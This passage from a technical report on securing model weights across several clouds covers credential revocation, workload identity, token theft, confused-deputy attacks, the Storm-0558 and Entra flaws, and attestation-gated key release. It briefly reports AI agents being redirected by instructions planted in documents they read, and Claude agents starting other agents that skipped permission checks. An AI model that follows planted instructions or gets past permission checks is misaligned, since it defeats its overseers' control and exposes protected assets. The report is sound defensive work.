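| Detection in 10 minutes, then waiting for expiry | 10 min | 60 min | 30 min | 100 min | 7.5 TB |
| Detection in 10 minutes, credential cancelled and connections closed | 10 min | 0 | 0 | 10 min | 0.75 TB |
| Detection after a day, then waiting for expiry | 24 h | 60 min | 30 min | 25.5 h | about 115 TB |

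Only the third case stops the thief before they have taken the whole model, with three minutes and 20 seconds to spare. Shorter-lived credentials help much less if detection takes a day. In the April 2026 incident with the data-labelling contractors, detection took up almost the entire window.

Weight theft is also hard to detect, because a healthy inference server must read all the weights at startup, as fast as it can. If an attacker uses a stolen workload identity to read 1 TB from storage in cloud C, the read looks much like a normal start. A developer would have to notice that the machine is unfamiliar, that nobody ordered a new replica, or that the data is leaving the serving network.

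Withdrawal takes effect sooner if the developer stores the weights as many smaller files and checks permission before each one. If the developer divides the 1 TB into 200 files of 5 GB, each takes four seconds to download at 10 gigabits per second. A withdrawal then stops the download within about four seconds of reaching the enforcement point, even if the connection stays open. Smaller files don't shorten the time to detection, so the developer also needs either better monitoring or a slower outbound connection.

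Withdrawing access works well against someone who misuses the service through a stolen account. They need the developer's machines for every answer, so the misuse stops when access does, and withdrawing it sooner reduces the harm. It works poorly against theft unless something else slows the copying. If an attacker has finished copying the weights, cancelling every credential a minute later doesn't affect the stolen copy. The same is true of customers' data on a smaller scale, since a 60-kilobyte document can be copied out in about 50 microseconds.

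### Telling the other clouds

If the developer discovers a stolen credential in cloud A, clouds B and C need to be notified too. Otherwise an identity that A now rejects may still work in C, which accepted it earlier and has nothing to trigger another check. Any delay in notification lengthens the exposure window.

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, maintains the Shared Signals Framework for this purpose. One system sends another a signed message about a security event, for example that an administrator has ended a session or that a user's credential has changed. The receiver checks the signature and may then close the session, ask for a new login or ignore the message, since the standard cannot force it to act. Because the format is shared, each pair of companies does not have to invent its own.

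Most of its standard events concern people's sessions, credentials and devices. A developer that wants to withdraw an inference server's access in three clouds may therefore have to write its own software to work through each provider's control plane. NIST noted in 2020 that the systems feeding information into access decisions often had no common open standard for exchanging it. This can lock a company into one group of suppliers. A multi-cloud developer also can't finish withdrawing access any faster than the slowest or least compatible cloud allows.

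Short-lived credentials are a useful fallback when messages get lost. If a workload's certificate expires after an hour and nobody renews it, its access in cloud C ends without any message from cloud A. But every legitimate server also has to renew on time, so a failure of the issuing system could stop the service in all three clouds.

### Joining the logs

The time to detect an intrusion depends heavily on the logs, and each cloud's logs record only part of what an intruder does. Suppose someone signs in to cloud A with an engineer's stolen account at 14:02 and changes an access rule at 14:05. At 14:09 an unfamiliar server in cloud C reads all the weights. Engineers sign in and change rules every day, and servers often read weights, so the three log entries are alarming only when viewed together, and no single provider has all of them.

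Chandramouli and Butcher require monitoring of each user's request and all the calls that follow from it, of the proxies and control planes, and of changes to the directories that list users and their rights. In the example, the gateway in A should therefore give each request a number that every later program writes to its own log. Someone investigating a strange answer from C can then trace the prompt's path through A.

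Administrative actions are harder to connect because they have no such number. The developer first has to convert three log formats into one, correct for differences between clocks, and record which accounts in A, B and C belong to the same person or program. If cloud C's entries arrive 15 minutes late, a thief sending data at 10 gigabits per second will have taken 1.125 TB before anyone can see the first entry. In a provider-run service, the provider holds most of the logs, so the developer can join only what the provider shares.

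The combined log is worth stealing. NIST points out that an attacker can learn from stored traffic records and access rules how the system fits together and which accounts are most valuable. It recommends protecting these records and rules with the strictest access rules and dedicated administrator accounts. The developer should probably keep the combined log where administrators of A, B or C who appear in it cannot edit it. The developer should also leave prompts and answers out of the log where possible.

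### Staff who need the weights

Some engineers need temporary access to the weights, for instance to investigate a fault. The simplest arrangement is to give them permanent permission. However, an engineer who needs access for two hours a month uses that permission only about 0.3% of the time. The rest of the time, the engineer doesn't need it, but it remains available to anyone who steals the account.

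Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company limits employees' access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must then approve the request when the employee makes it. The permission ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that one compromised account exposes the weights, and leaves its security team less activity to monitor.

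The time limit alone would not stop a thief, who could move 9 TB in two hours at 10 gigabits per second. Requiring a second person's approval matters more, because a thief with one stolen account must also persuade a colleague who may know that no such work is planned. This protection fails if the colleague approves the request without reading it, or if the thief controls the identity system and can supply both approvals.

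People can't approve machines' requests in the same way. If each of the 150 replicas restarts once a day, a second person would have to approve 150 reads of the weights daily and would soon approve them without checking. The developer can instead require two-person approval for changes to the software and rules that determine which machines may read the weights. Anthropic does something like this for the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes there need additional reviews, and engineers must sign every change cryptographically.

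AI agents fall somewhere between staff and machines. NIST warned in 2020 that software agents with administrative tasks might face weaker login requirements than people, such as an API key instead of multifactor login. An attacker could then trick an agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do. NIST left open how such agents should authenticate themselves. Given the incident in which Claude agents started other agents that skipped permission checks, it seems sensible to let an agent request access to weights but never act as the second approver.

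Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including multifactor login, role-based access, audit logs, protection against insiders and access approval for model deployments. These are the right controls, but each partner operates them itself, and the report gives no results of any check on them. Anthropic also says it is still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its own controls. It deserves some credit for admitting this, since large companies usually have such exceptions and few mention them.

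### Guidance for AI, and the missing measurements

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adjust them to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for users of generative AI, users of predictive AI, AI agents working alone or together, and AI developers. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The name changed in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

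The overlay for developers would matter most here. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would connect the catalogue to existing NIST guidance on secure development and on misuse of powerful models. But the latest document on the project's page is still an outline from January 2026. It covers predictive AI, using machinery maintenance forecasts and job applicant screening as examples (NIST, 2026). NIST planned the first full drafts for spring 2026 and the final versions of the whole series for 2027, if resources allow.

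The outline usefully extends least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than the task requires, to services, models and pipelines as well as users. Its sample controls also include preventing unauthorised transfers of data out of the system. However, it assumes that the organisation already meets NIST's baseline for systems of moderate impact, the middle of three levels, where a breach would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. That baseline may suit a tool for screening applicants, but it looks too low for the weights of a leading model. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption, and developers would do well to object.

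The NSA's guidance is much further along, but it serves a different purpose. NSA released it in two steps in January 2026 to help organisations reach a maturity level defined by the US defence department. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) lists 42 capabilities and 91 activities for that level. Of these activities, 36 belong to Phase One and 41 to Phase Two, according to Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026). A developer can use these activities to organise its ordinary access control. NSA's list of what zero trust involves includes AI as a tool for detecting attacks and automating the response, which is a different problem from protecting a model's weights on another company's servers.

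Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* (March 2026) applies three familiar principles to AI systems: verify explicitly, grant the least privilege and assume a breach. The accompanying workshop covers 700 controls across all areas of security. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) added automated checks of a customer's AI settings and 91 tasks for secure software development, four of which deal directly with AI-assisted programming. Most of this is for companies that use AI agents and assistants. It can help them stop an agent from reading the wrong files, but it offers little to a developer that has to protect 150 unencrypted copies of a model.

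RAND addresses the problem more directly in a list of controls for model weights. It recommends role-based access, a central inventory of models in use, restricted network access, and separate systems for storing and processing weights. The list matches each control with the threats it should reduce, but gives no estimates of the reduction.

None of these publications measures how much zero trust reduces theft or misuse. Counting controls shows how much work a company has done, and a maturity level shows how closely it has followed the plan. Comparing companies with and without zero trust would not isolate its effect, because those that adopt it probably also spend more on other security. The case for zero trust therefore rests mainly on its logic, which is strong for stolen logins and for intruders who move from one system to the next. The exposure window calculation gives less reason for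 confidence that it prevents theft of weights.

A developer can measure how long access continues after it is cancelled. Without warning the security team, it can create a test identity, use it to start downloading a harmless 1 TB file in cloud C, and then cancel the identity's access in cloud A. The delay is the time from the cancellation to the last byte received. Repeating the test without the cancellation shows how long the team takes to notice the download. Anthropic says it runs simulated attacks on its own systems, but its 2025 report doesn't give these times. Published times from several developers would be more useful than another list of controls.

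## Proving which software is asking

To grant or cancel a server's access, a developer must be able to tell that server from an impostor. People prove who they are with passwords and security keys, but an inference server that starts automatically when traffic rises has nobody to log it in.

### Keys stored on servers

Suppose the developer has so far stored a new version of its model only in cloud A, so servers in clouds B and C have to fetch it from there. The simplest arrangement is to create an account in A with a long-lived key and copy the key to every server. With 50 replicas in each of the other two clouds, there are at least 100 copies of the key, and probably more in configuration files, machine images and backups.

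Anyone who finds a copy of the key can read the weights from anywhere. If the key is valid for a year and leaks at a random moment, the thief can use it for six months on average, compared with 30 minutes for a credential that lasts an hour. Cloud A's log is little help in identifying the thief, because the thief and all 100 servers use the same account. Replacing the key also gives operators a good reason to delay, because they must update every server in two clouds before the old key stops working.

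Keys can also leak without a break-in. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) warns that applications may write request headers, including credentials, to logs that systems with looser access rules can read.

A new server that holds no secret needs another system to confirm its identity, and the platform that started it is best placed to do so. A password vault doesn't solve the problem, because the server still needs a credential to open the vault. Network addresses aren't reliable proof of identity either, because clouds constantly reassign them.

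### How SPIRE verifies a machine and a program

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* divides the standard into a name format, a signed document that carries the name, and a local interface where a program gets that document. In the name `spiffe://cloud-b.example/inference`, for example, `cloud-b.example` is the trust domain, which covers all programs whose identities come from one authority. The path `/inference` identifies a program in that domain.

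The SPIRE server is the authority that signs identities. It keeps a register of names and the conditions a program must meet to receive each name, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*. Every machine runs a SPIRE agent, which deals with the programs there.

The server verifies the machine first. On a rented machine, the agent can present a statement from the cloud provider certifying the machine's identity and the account it belongs to. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes a simpler method, in which the server generates a single-use code, called a join token, and an operator supplies it to the agent at startup. This works on any Linux machine, but someone has to deliver a code to each one, which is tedious when the number of replicas changes with demand. Once the server accepts the machine, it gives the agent an identity of its own.

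The agent can then verify programs. When the inference server calls it over a local connection, the agent queries the operating system about the caller, so the server needs no password. The agent can check properties such as the user account, Kubernetes labels and container image fingerprint, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, a vendor's description. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* also lists job information from Slurm, a scheduler common on training clusters. If the properties match an entry in the register, the program receives its credential. The machine generates the program's private key, so the key doesn't have to cross the network.

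Operators decide how strict each entry is. If an entry requires only user account 1001, any program running under that account gets the inference server's name. If it also requires the image's fingerprint, only one build qualifies, but operators have to update the entry with every release.

### What the credential contains

The credential can be a certificate or a short signed text called a token (not the kind of token a model reads). The certificate contains the program's name, a public key and an expiry time. To use it, the program must open an encrypted connection and, while doing so, prove that it holds the matching private key.

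SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* requires the ordinary SPIFFE token to include a subject (the program's name), an audience (the service that should accept the token), and an expiry time. The token contains no key, so anyone who holds it can use it, and engineers call it a bearer token. Evertrust, a vendor, gives SPIRE's default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for these tokens. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* describes a newer token that contains a key, though the project still labels the format incubating.

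| | Certificate | Bearer token | Key-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Name, public key, expiry | Name, audience, expiry | Name, public key, expiry |
| What a thief needs to impersonate the program | The private key as well | Only the token | The private key as well, or a proof that is still valid |
| Advised or typical lifetime | Minutes to hours | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours |
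| What it usually authenticates | A connection | A request | A request |

### How two trust domains exchange keys

To verify a credential from cloud B, a program in cloud A needs the public keys of B's trust domain. Each domain publishes its keys in a file, called a bundle, at a fixed address. The SPIRE server in A needs three settings to fetch B's bundle: the address, the method for authenticating the machine at that address, and the name of B's trust domain, which the bundle doesn't include.

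SPIFFE allows two methods of authenticating the exchange of bundles. One uses the certificates that ordinary websites use, which is easy to set up but makes the exchange depend on the companies that issue them. The other uses SPIFFE's own certificates, which avoids that dependence but requires an operator to supply the first bundle by some other secure route.

Domains replace their signing keys every few weeks or even days, so A should download B's bundle every five minutes unless B sets another interval. B should publish a new key three to five intervals before using it, which is 15 to 25 minutes at the default. If B starts signing with the new key too early, servers in A reject B's programs until they have that key.

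The verifier reads the trust domain in the caller's name and checks the certificate against only that domain's bundle. If it has no bundle for the domain, it treats the caller as untrusted. A must never merge the bundles of B and C into one pool of trusted keys, because anyone with C's signing key could then sign a certificate in the name of B's inference server, and programs in A would accept it.

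Exchanging keys lets a program in A recognise B's inference server, but the developer still has to decide what that server may do.

### Reading cloud A's weights from cloud B

Cloud A's storage service uses A's own identity system, so the inference server in B must first exchange its SPIFFE credential for one that A issues. SPIFFE lists Google's Workload Identity Federation as accepting both its certificates and its tokens for this purpose, and AWS's IAM Roles Anywhere as accepting the certificates. With a bearer token, the exchange works as follows:

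1. The inference server asks its SPIRE agent for a token whose audience is cloud A's token service.
2. The agent checks the server's properties and returns a signed token, valid for five minutes.
3. The server sends the token to A's token service over an encrypted connection.
4. The token service verifies the signature with the issuer's public keys and checks the expiry time. It then compares the issuer, subject and audience with the conditions that the developer has set.
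5. If everything matches, the service returns a temporary credential for a role that may read one folder of weights and do nothing else. In this example, the credential lasts an hour.
6. The server presents the credential to A's storage service, which checks the role's permissions and sends the encrypted files.

SPIFFE doesn't require an issuer field in its tokens, but A's token service needs one to find the right keys, so the developer has to configure SPIRE to add it. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would require any token service to check that the token contains a subject, an audience and an expiry time. The developer would still have to decide which subjects to allow.

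Each of the three conditions excludes a different group of impostors:

| Condition | Narrow setting | Over-broad setting | Who else gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The developer's SPIRE server in B | Any issuer that publishes its keys | Anyone who can run an issuer |
| Subject | `spiffe://cloud-b.example/inference` | `spiffe://cloud-b.example/*` | Every other program in B's trust domain |
| Audience | Cloud A's token service | `production` | Any service that has received such a token from the inference server |

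The wildcard in the subject condition is probably the easiest mistake to make, because it saves the developer from listing programs one by one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's trust domain contains 400 programs, including log collectors and test tools, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of being compromised. If the wildcard gives them all access to the weights, the yearly chance that an attacker controls at least one program with access is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%, compared with 0.1% if only the inference server has access. A test tool therefore shouldn't have the same access as the inference server.

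A wildcard is worse if the issuer serves many companies. Some software-building platforms sign tokens for all their customers under one issuer name, and only the subject distinguishes one customer from another. A condition that accepts any subject from such an issuer lets in anyone with an account on the platform.

The issuer condition also fails, less obviously, if the token service gets its verification keys from wherever the token directs it. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can then run an issuer, sign a token and supply the key that verifies it. The developer should instead set in advance which issuer and keys belong to each trust domain.

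None of these mistakes causes an error in normal use, because the real inference server gets its weights under the broad settings too. A developer therefore has to test requests that should fail. It can send A three tokens, one from a test program, one meant for another service and one from an unknown issuer, and raise an alarm if any of them works.

Protecting privacy can also make narrow conditions harder to enforce. Salowey and colleagues suggest that a proxy at the edge of a trust domain replace detailed program names with general ones, so that outsiders learn less about the internal design. But if B's proxy replaced every name with `serving`, A could no longer tell the inference server from the router. For weights, sharing the exact name seems worth the small loss of privacy.

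### Stolen tokens and misled services

A bearer token is easy to steal because a program has to send the token to use it. SPIFFE therefore strongly recommends naming only one audience in each token. If the inference server's token named both the router and cloud A's token service, an attacker who controlled the router could forward the token to A and impersonate the inference server. A single audience prevents this, but an attacker could still steal a token meant for A from a log or from a proxy on the way to A.

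A stolen token expires after five minutes, but a thief who exchanges it just before then gets a credential that lasts an hour, so the theft can continue for almost 65 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, that is enough time to copy the example model more than four times.

An attacker may not need to steal a credential. Suppose a publishing program in cloud A is allowed to read the weights and copy them to other clouds. An attacker with no access to the weights gives the program a false job that names the attacker's own storage as the destination. Cloud A's storage service releases the files because the request carries a valid credential from the right program. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

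In a related attack, server-side request forgery, an outsider makes a program send a request that the outsider has chosen. For example, a tool that fetches web pages for customers might accept an address inside the cloud. Some clouds deliver credentials to programs through an internal address, so the tool could fetch its own credential and return it to the customer.

The publishing program should therefore accept only a short list of destinations, and the web tool should have no rights to the weights. Salowey and colleagues also describe passing along signed information about who or what started a request. The storage service could then check both whether that person or program may have the weights and whether the publishing program may copy them. This takes more work, because every program along the way has to preserve the information and the last one has to check it.

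AI agents are prone to becoming confused deputies because a document they read can contain an attacker's instructions. Salowey and colleagues' draft requires an agent acting for a user to stay within that user's authority. Requests the agent makes on its own initiative must be distinguishable from those it makes for a user, for example through a separate identity. An agent that hands a task to another must restate which permissions go with the task. Otherwise, a long chain of agents could end up with access that nobody meant to grant.

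### Stolen signing keys, a flaw at Microsoft, and outages

Anyone who steals an issuer's signing key can create a valid token for any program in that issuer's trust domain. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key from 2016 to forge tokens for email accounts. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that its business email service accepted tokens signed with it. The group read mail at about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a replacement led to a major outage.

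CVE-2025-55241 was a flaw in Entra ID, the identity system that Azure customers use. Its finder describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025). Microsoft's own services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for users. A service such as Exchange obtained a signed Actor token and placed it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. An older interface for managing Entra accepted the pair without checking that both named the same tenant. An attacker could exploit the flaw without stealing a signing key.

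The researcher obtained an Actor token in his own test tenant and changed the tenant number in the unsigned part. He expected a refusal, but the interface returned only an error that the user did not exist. When he supplied the number of a real user in another of his test tenants, it returned that tenant's data. Microsoft assigned these user numbers in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed one within minutes to hours. The attacker could then have looked up an administrator, acted as that administrator, and taken control of the tenant's Azure resources.

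Customers could not have prevented this with stricter settings, because Actor tokens bypassed their access policies. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. Neither issuing the tokens nor reading data through the old interface left a log entry. Changes were usually logged, but under the name of the administrator the attacker had impersonated. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) records the highest possible severity score, 10. Microsoft deployed a fix three days after the flaw was reported on 14 July 2025 and later restricted the tokens further. It found no sign of abuse in its own records.

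In both cases the signature was genuine, but the service did not check whether the signer had authority over the account. The more of a developer's clouds rely on one identity system, the more a flaw in that system exposes. A developer that controlled access to all three stored copies of its model through Entra would have exposed all three to the 2025 flaw. If it had used Entra only for the copy in Azure, it would have exposed only that copy, though a thief needs just one to steal the model.

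A shared issuer can also fail. Suppose one SPIRE server issues one-hour certificates to all 150 replicas, and each replica renews its certificate after 30 minutes. When the issuer fails, every certificate has between 30 and 60 minutes left. If the renewals were evenly spread, half of the replicas have no valid certificate after 45 minutes, and none has one after an hour. Replicas with expired certificates still hold the weights in memory but can't authenticate new connections from the router. A replica that starts during the outage can't get a certificate at all.

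With 24-hour certificates, the service could keep running for at least 12 hours without the issuer, but someone who stole a private key could use it for up to 24 hours. Running several copies of the issuer in each cloud seems better than lengthening certificate lifetimes, although each copy needs access to a signing key, which then has to be protected in more places.

### Binding credentials to keys and separating trust domains

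A stolen token is of little use if it is bound to a private key that the thief does not have. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group is working on this. In its draft of 30 October 2026, Campbell and colleagues define a certificate and a token that each contain the program's public key. Every time a program presents the token, it must also present a proof signed with its private key, and the recipient must check both. The token typically lasts for hours and the proof for minutes.

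The best proofs cover a single action. For weights stored as 200 files of 5 GB, a proof could be valid for one file, at one storage service, for 30 seconds. Someone who copies this proof can't request the other 199 files, but may be able to repeat the original request and receive the same 5 GB file. The storage service can prevent that by accepting each proof only once, which requires keeping a record of used proofs until they expire.

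WIMSE's certificate is ready for use because it matches the SPIFFE certificates that many companies already have, but its token isn't ready yet. The October draft lists four implementations, none past beta, and the draft may still change. Cloud services that exchange ordinary tokens also need changes before they can accept the new kind safely. SPIFFE warns that such a service might treat it as a bearer token and accept it without checking the proof. For now, a developer whose servers in B need access to A should use certificates for the exchange where A accepts them. The temporary credential that A returns may still be vulnerable to theft, depending on how A designs it.

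A private key doesn't help against a confused deputy, because the real program signs the attacker's request. It also doesn't help against a stolen issuer key, since the thief can generate a new private key and sign a credential for it.

Separate trust domains for A, B and C limit what a thief can do with a stolen issuer key. Campbell and colleagues require a verifier to check a credential only against the keys of the trust domain it names, so a thief with C's signing key can't impersonate programs from B. The Entra case gives some indirect support for this design. Microsoft's national clouds, which serve particular governments or countries, use their own signing keys. The researcher who found the flaw therefore thought an attack from the public cloud probably couldn't have reached them, but he couldn't test this because he had no access to those clouds.

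Separating the domains doesn't protect the weights if every domain is allowed to read them. A thief with B's signing key can forge the name of B's inference server and download the new model from A, as in the example. It would be safer to have the publishing program in A copy each new model to B and C, and have the inference servers there read the local copy. Then no identity from B or C would have any rights in A. The publishing program would need permission to write in all three clouds, so the developer should have a second person approve its jobs and compare fingerprints of the copies afterwards.

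Short-lived signing keys also help, provided verifiers stop trusting the old ones. The key from 2016 that Storm-0558 used still worked seven years later. If B removes a stolen key from its bundle, A receives the change at its next download, normally within five minutes, and then has to pass it on to its own programs. WIMSE defines no method for revoking individual credentials and relies mainly on short lifetimes. If someone has copied a server's private key, the server's credential therefore stays valid until it expires, even after the server is shut down.

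### The same name, different code

A workload identity is usually the name of a role that many machines share. If all 50 inference servers in cloud B use the same name, cloud A can't tell from it which server read the weights. Campbell and colleagues allow each token to carry a serial number, which an investigator can use to match cloud A's log with the issuer's. However, SPIRE and similar systems may give the same token to two copies of a program on one machine.

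The name is also weak evidence of what code is running. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the inference server can run new code inside the same process, under the same user account and labels. The agent's checks still pass, so it renews the credential every hour. Checking the image's fingerprint detects a replaced image, but not a change made in memory after the program starts.

The agent depends on what the operating system reports. Anyone who controls the host can falsify that report or copy a private key from ordinary memory, and in a rented data centre this may include the provider's administrators. SPIRE can therefore protect the developer from an outsider who pretends to be a server in B, but not from someone who controls a real server there.

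Campbell and colleagues warn verifiers not to infer from a WIMSE credential alone that hardware protects the private key or that anyone has measured the running code. Even when correctly configured, cloud A will send the encrypted weights to an altered inference server in cloud B just as it would to the original. Cloud A therefore needs evidence about the machine and its code before it releases the decryption key.

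## Encrypting the weights and releasing keys to verified machines

Encrypted weights are of little use to a thief without the key, so cloud A can tolerate an occasional mistake about who downloads the files if it makes none about who gets the key. The developer then has to guard a key of a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte of weights, and decide which machines may receive the key.

### One key inside another

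Developers usually protect large files with envelope encryption, which uses two keys. The data key encrypts the weights. The key encryption key encrypts ("wraps") the data key and never leaves the key management service. The developer can store the wrapped data key next to the weights. To load the model, a machine sends the wrapped key to the service, gets the data key back and decrypts the files itself. A typical data key is 32 bytes long, so the service handles very little data even with 150 replicas.

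Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief then needs permission under the service's policy rather than knowledge of a key. A good service offers only fixed operations, such as decrypting, and never gives out the key encryption key. The developer can replace that key with little work by wrapping the same 32-byte data key again. This doesn't help if a thief already has the data key. The developer must then encrypt the whole 1 TB of weights under a new data key, and the old one still opens any stolen copy of the old files.

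Model weights can exceed encryption size limits that most business data never reaches. AES-GCM, a widely used method that also detects altered files, can safely encrypt only about 69 GB in one piece, so the 1 TB model needs at least 15 pieces. The 200 files of 5 GB from the earlier example are small enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies with one key. The developer could use a separate data key for each copy in A, B and C, so that a key leaked in C would open only the files from C.

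The encrypted files still need protection, because a thief can store them and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

### How a machine gets the key

The release protocol in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper assumes that an attacker controls everything on the host outside the trusted execution environment. A loader program runs inside. Its job is to decrypt the weights and run the model, and it can reach the outside world only through the host. The steps are:

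1. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
2. The loader requests an attestation from the hardware. The hardware signs a document containing the loader's measurements and the temporary public key.
3. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the key service, through the host, and sends the attestation and the wrapped data key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones.
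5. If they match, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights.

A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. As a machine starts, security hardware adds each component to a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

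The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. An attacker who replaces one component can't restore the approved value by adding another later.

The signature in step 2 has to cover the public key as well as the measurements. Otherwise the host could attach its own public key to a genuine attestation and receive a data key that it could decrypt. When the public key is signed, the host only carries ciphertext. Replaying an old attestation doesn't help the host much either, because the service encrypts its reply with the public key in that attestation, and the host doesn't have the matching private key.

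The loader contains no secrets, because its image is normally unencrypted and anyone could extract a password hidden there. One loader can serve many models, and it may rarely need to change if its designers keep it generic.

### Where to keep the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three possible places for the key service.

| Place | Advantage | Who could still misuse the key | Main difficulty |
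|---|---|---|---|
| The hosting cloud's own key service | Ready to use, often with built-in attestation checks | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account | Keeping control of the policy |
| The developer's own service, elsewhere | A stolen account in the hosting cloud can't change the rules | Whoever controls the machine it runs on | Building it securely, checking attestations correctly, and using an outside network |
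| Inside the trusted execution environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Whoever breaks that environment or its software | Keeping the key when the environment stops |

The paper's example of a stolen administrator account shows the weakness of the first option. The developer keeps both the encrypted weights and the key service in AWS, with a policy that allows decryption only for the approved loader. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account finds the files in storage and sees which key protects them. The attacker then edits the policy to give their own account permission to decrypt, submits the wrapped data key and gets the unwrapped key back. They can now decrypt the weights without breaking a cipher or interacting with the trusted execution environment.

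If a customer creates a key in AWS without writing a policy, AWS writes one that gives the customer's account full access, including decryption. AWS suggests excluding decryption from that general permission, but an administrator who can still edit the policy can add it back. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore effectively read the weights.

The security tool Prowler has an automated check, *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, that flags any such key whose policy allows decryption without attestation and rates the fault as high severity. A check that runs every hour would probably miss an attacker who edits the policy, decrypts 32 bytes and restores the old policy within a minute. An alarm triggered by the edit itself would be faster, and requiring a second person to approve every edit would be better still.

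Under the second option, a key service in A could serve the replicas in B and C, but A also stores a copy of the weights, so its provider would hold both the files and the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the protection broken wherever another party hosts the key service and only software rules restrain that party. If the developer instead kept the key for A's copy in B, or all three keys on its own premises, an attacker would have to get into two organisations.

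RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option. Some trusted execution environments have no permanent storage, so a key service running in one has to keep its key in memory and run without interruption. If a power cut erases the key, the developer has to encrypt the model again from another copy, and loses the model if it has destroyed that copy for safety. The developer would therefore want several key services in different buildings, each of which checks another's attestation before sharing the key with it.

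The second option currently seems the best of the three for a leading model served from several clouds, but only if the developer has engineers who can build it well. A badly written key service could be worse than Amazon's.

### Keeping the key service offline

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This suits a model with few users. If a restricted model has three replicas that each restart once a week, an engineer can connect the service three times a week and watch each key release.

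Keeping the key-release service offline between uses suits a popular model much less well. If each of the 150 replicas restarts once a day, the service releases a key every 9.6 minutes on average, which is too often for staff to connect it by hand. If software connects it whenever a request arrives, an attacker's request will connect it too. The developer could instead let the service come online only after the developer's scheduling system has ordered a new replica. Planned restarts could share one short period each day, but a replica that crashed outside that period would have to wait for the next one.

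Whether or not the service stays online, the developer should log every key release and compare the log with the replicas it ordered. If it ordered 150 replicas and the service released 151 keys, the extra release needs to be explained.

### Approving each software release

Every new version of the loader has a new measurement, so the developer has to add it to the approved list before the rollout and remove the old one afterwards. If the developer forgets to add the new measurement, new replicas can't start. Removing the old one is easier to forget, because nothing stops working if it stays on the list.

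An old version of the loader can be dangerous if it stays on the approved list. Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside version 7.1, and the developer moves to 7.2 but leaves 7.1 on the list. An attacker who controls a host can start 7.1, let it obtain the key in the normal way, and use the flaw to read the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. With monthly releases and no removals, an attacker would have 24 versions to choose from after two years.

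To avoid editing the list so often, a developer can approve a signing key instead of each software version. Google lets a policy specify the key's fingerprint in place of an image's hash, so any image signed with that key qualifies. AWS has something similar, but its *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* warns that old images keep passing until the developer creates a new certificate, adds it to the policy and updates its images. Approving a key saves work on every ordinary release but doesn't exclude the old version when someone finds a flaw in it. For weights, a list of exact measurements seems worth the extra work, especially if the loader seldom changes.

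Google also labels versions of the system image that runs under the customer's program. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, an image keeps the label LATEST for only about a month, and Google advises against requiring it for long-running programs because a newer image may appear while they are running. If the label were required, an inference server that had been up for six weeks could fail its next check even though nothing was wrong with it.

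Measurements describe how a machine started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a later change to an instance's software appears in its measurement only after a restart, and only if the change survives the restart. Key release therefore keeps the key from a loader that someone altered before it started. Like a workload identity, it doesn't detect an attacker who breaks into the genuine loader later.

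### Builds that others can repeat

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the approved loader has a function that writes the weights to a file, the hardware will still sign the loader's measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code.

Someone also has to check that the program came from that source code. An attacker who controls the build machine can add code to the finished program that isn't in the source. In a reproducible build, several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results byte for byte. If the cloud provider publishes the loader and the developer's own build has the same hash, neither can have added code during the build without the other.

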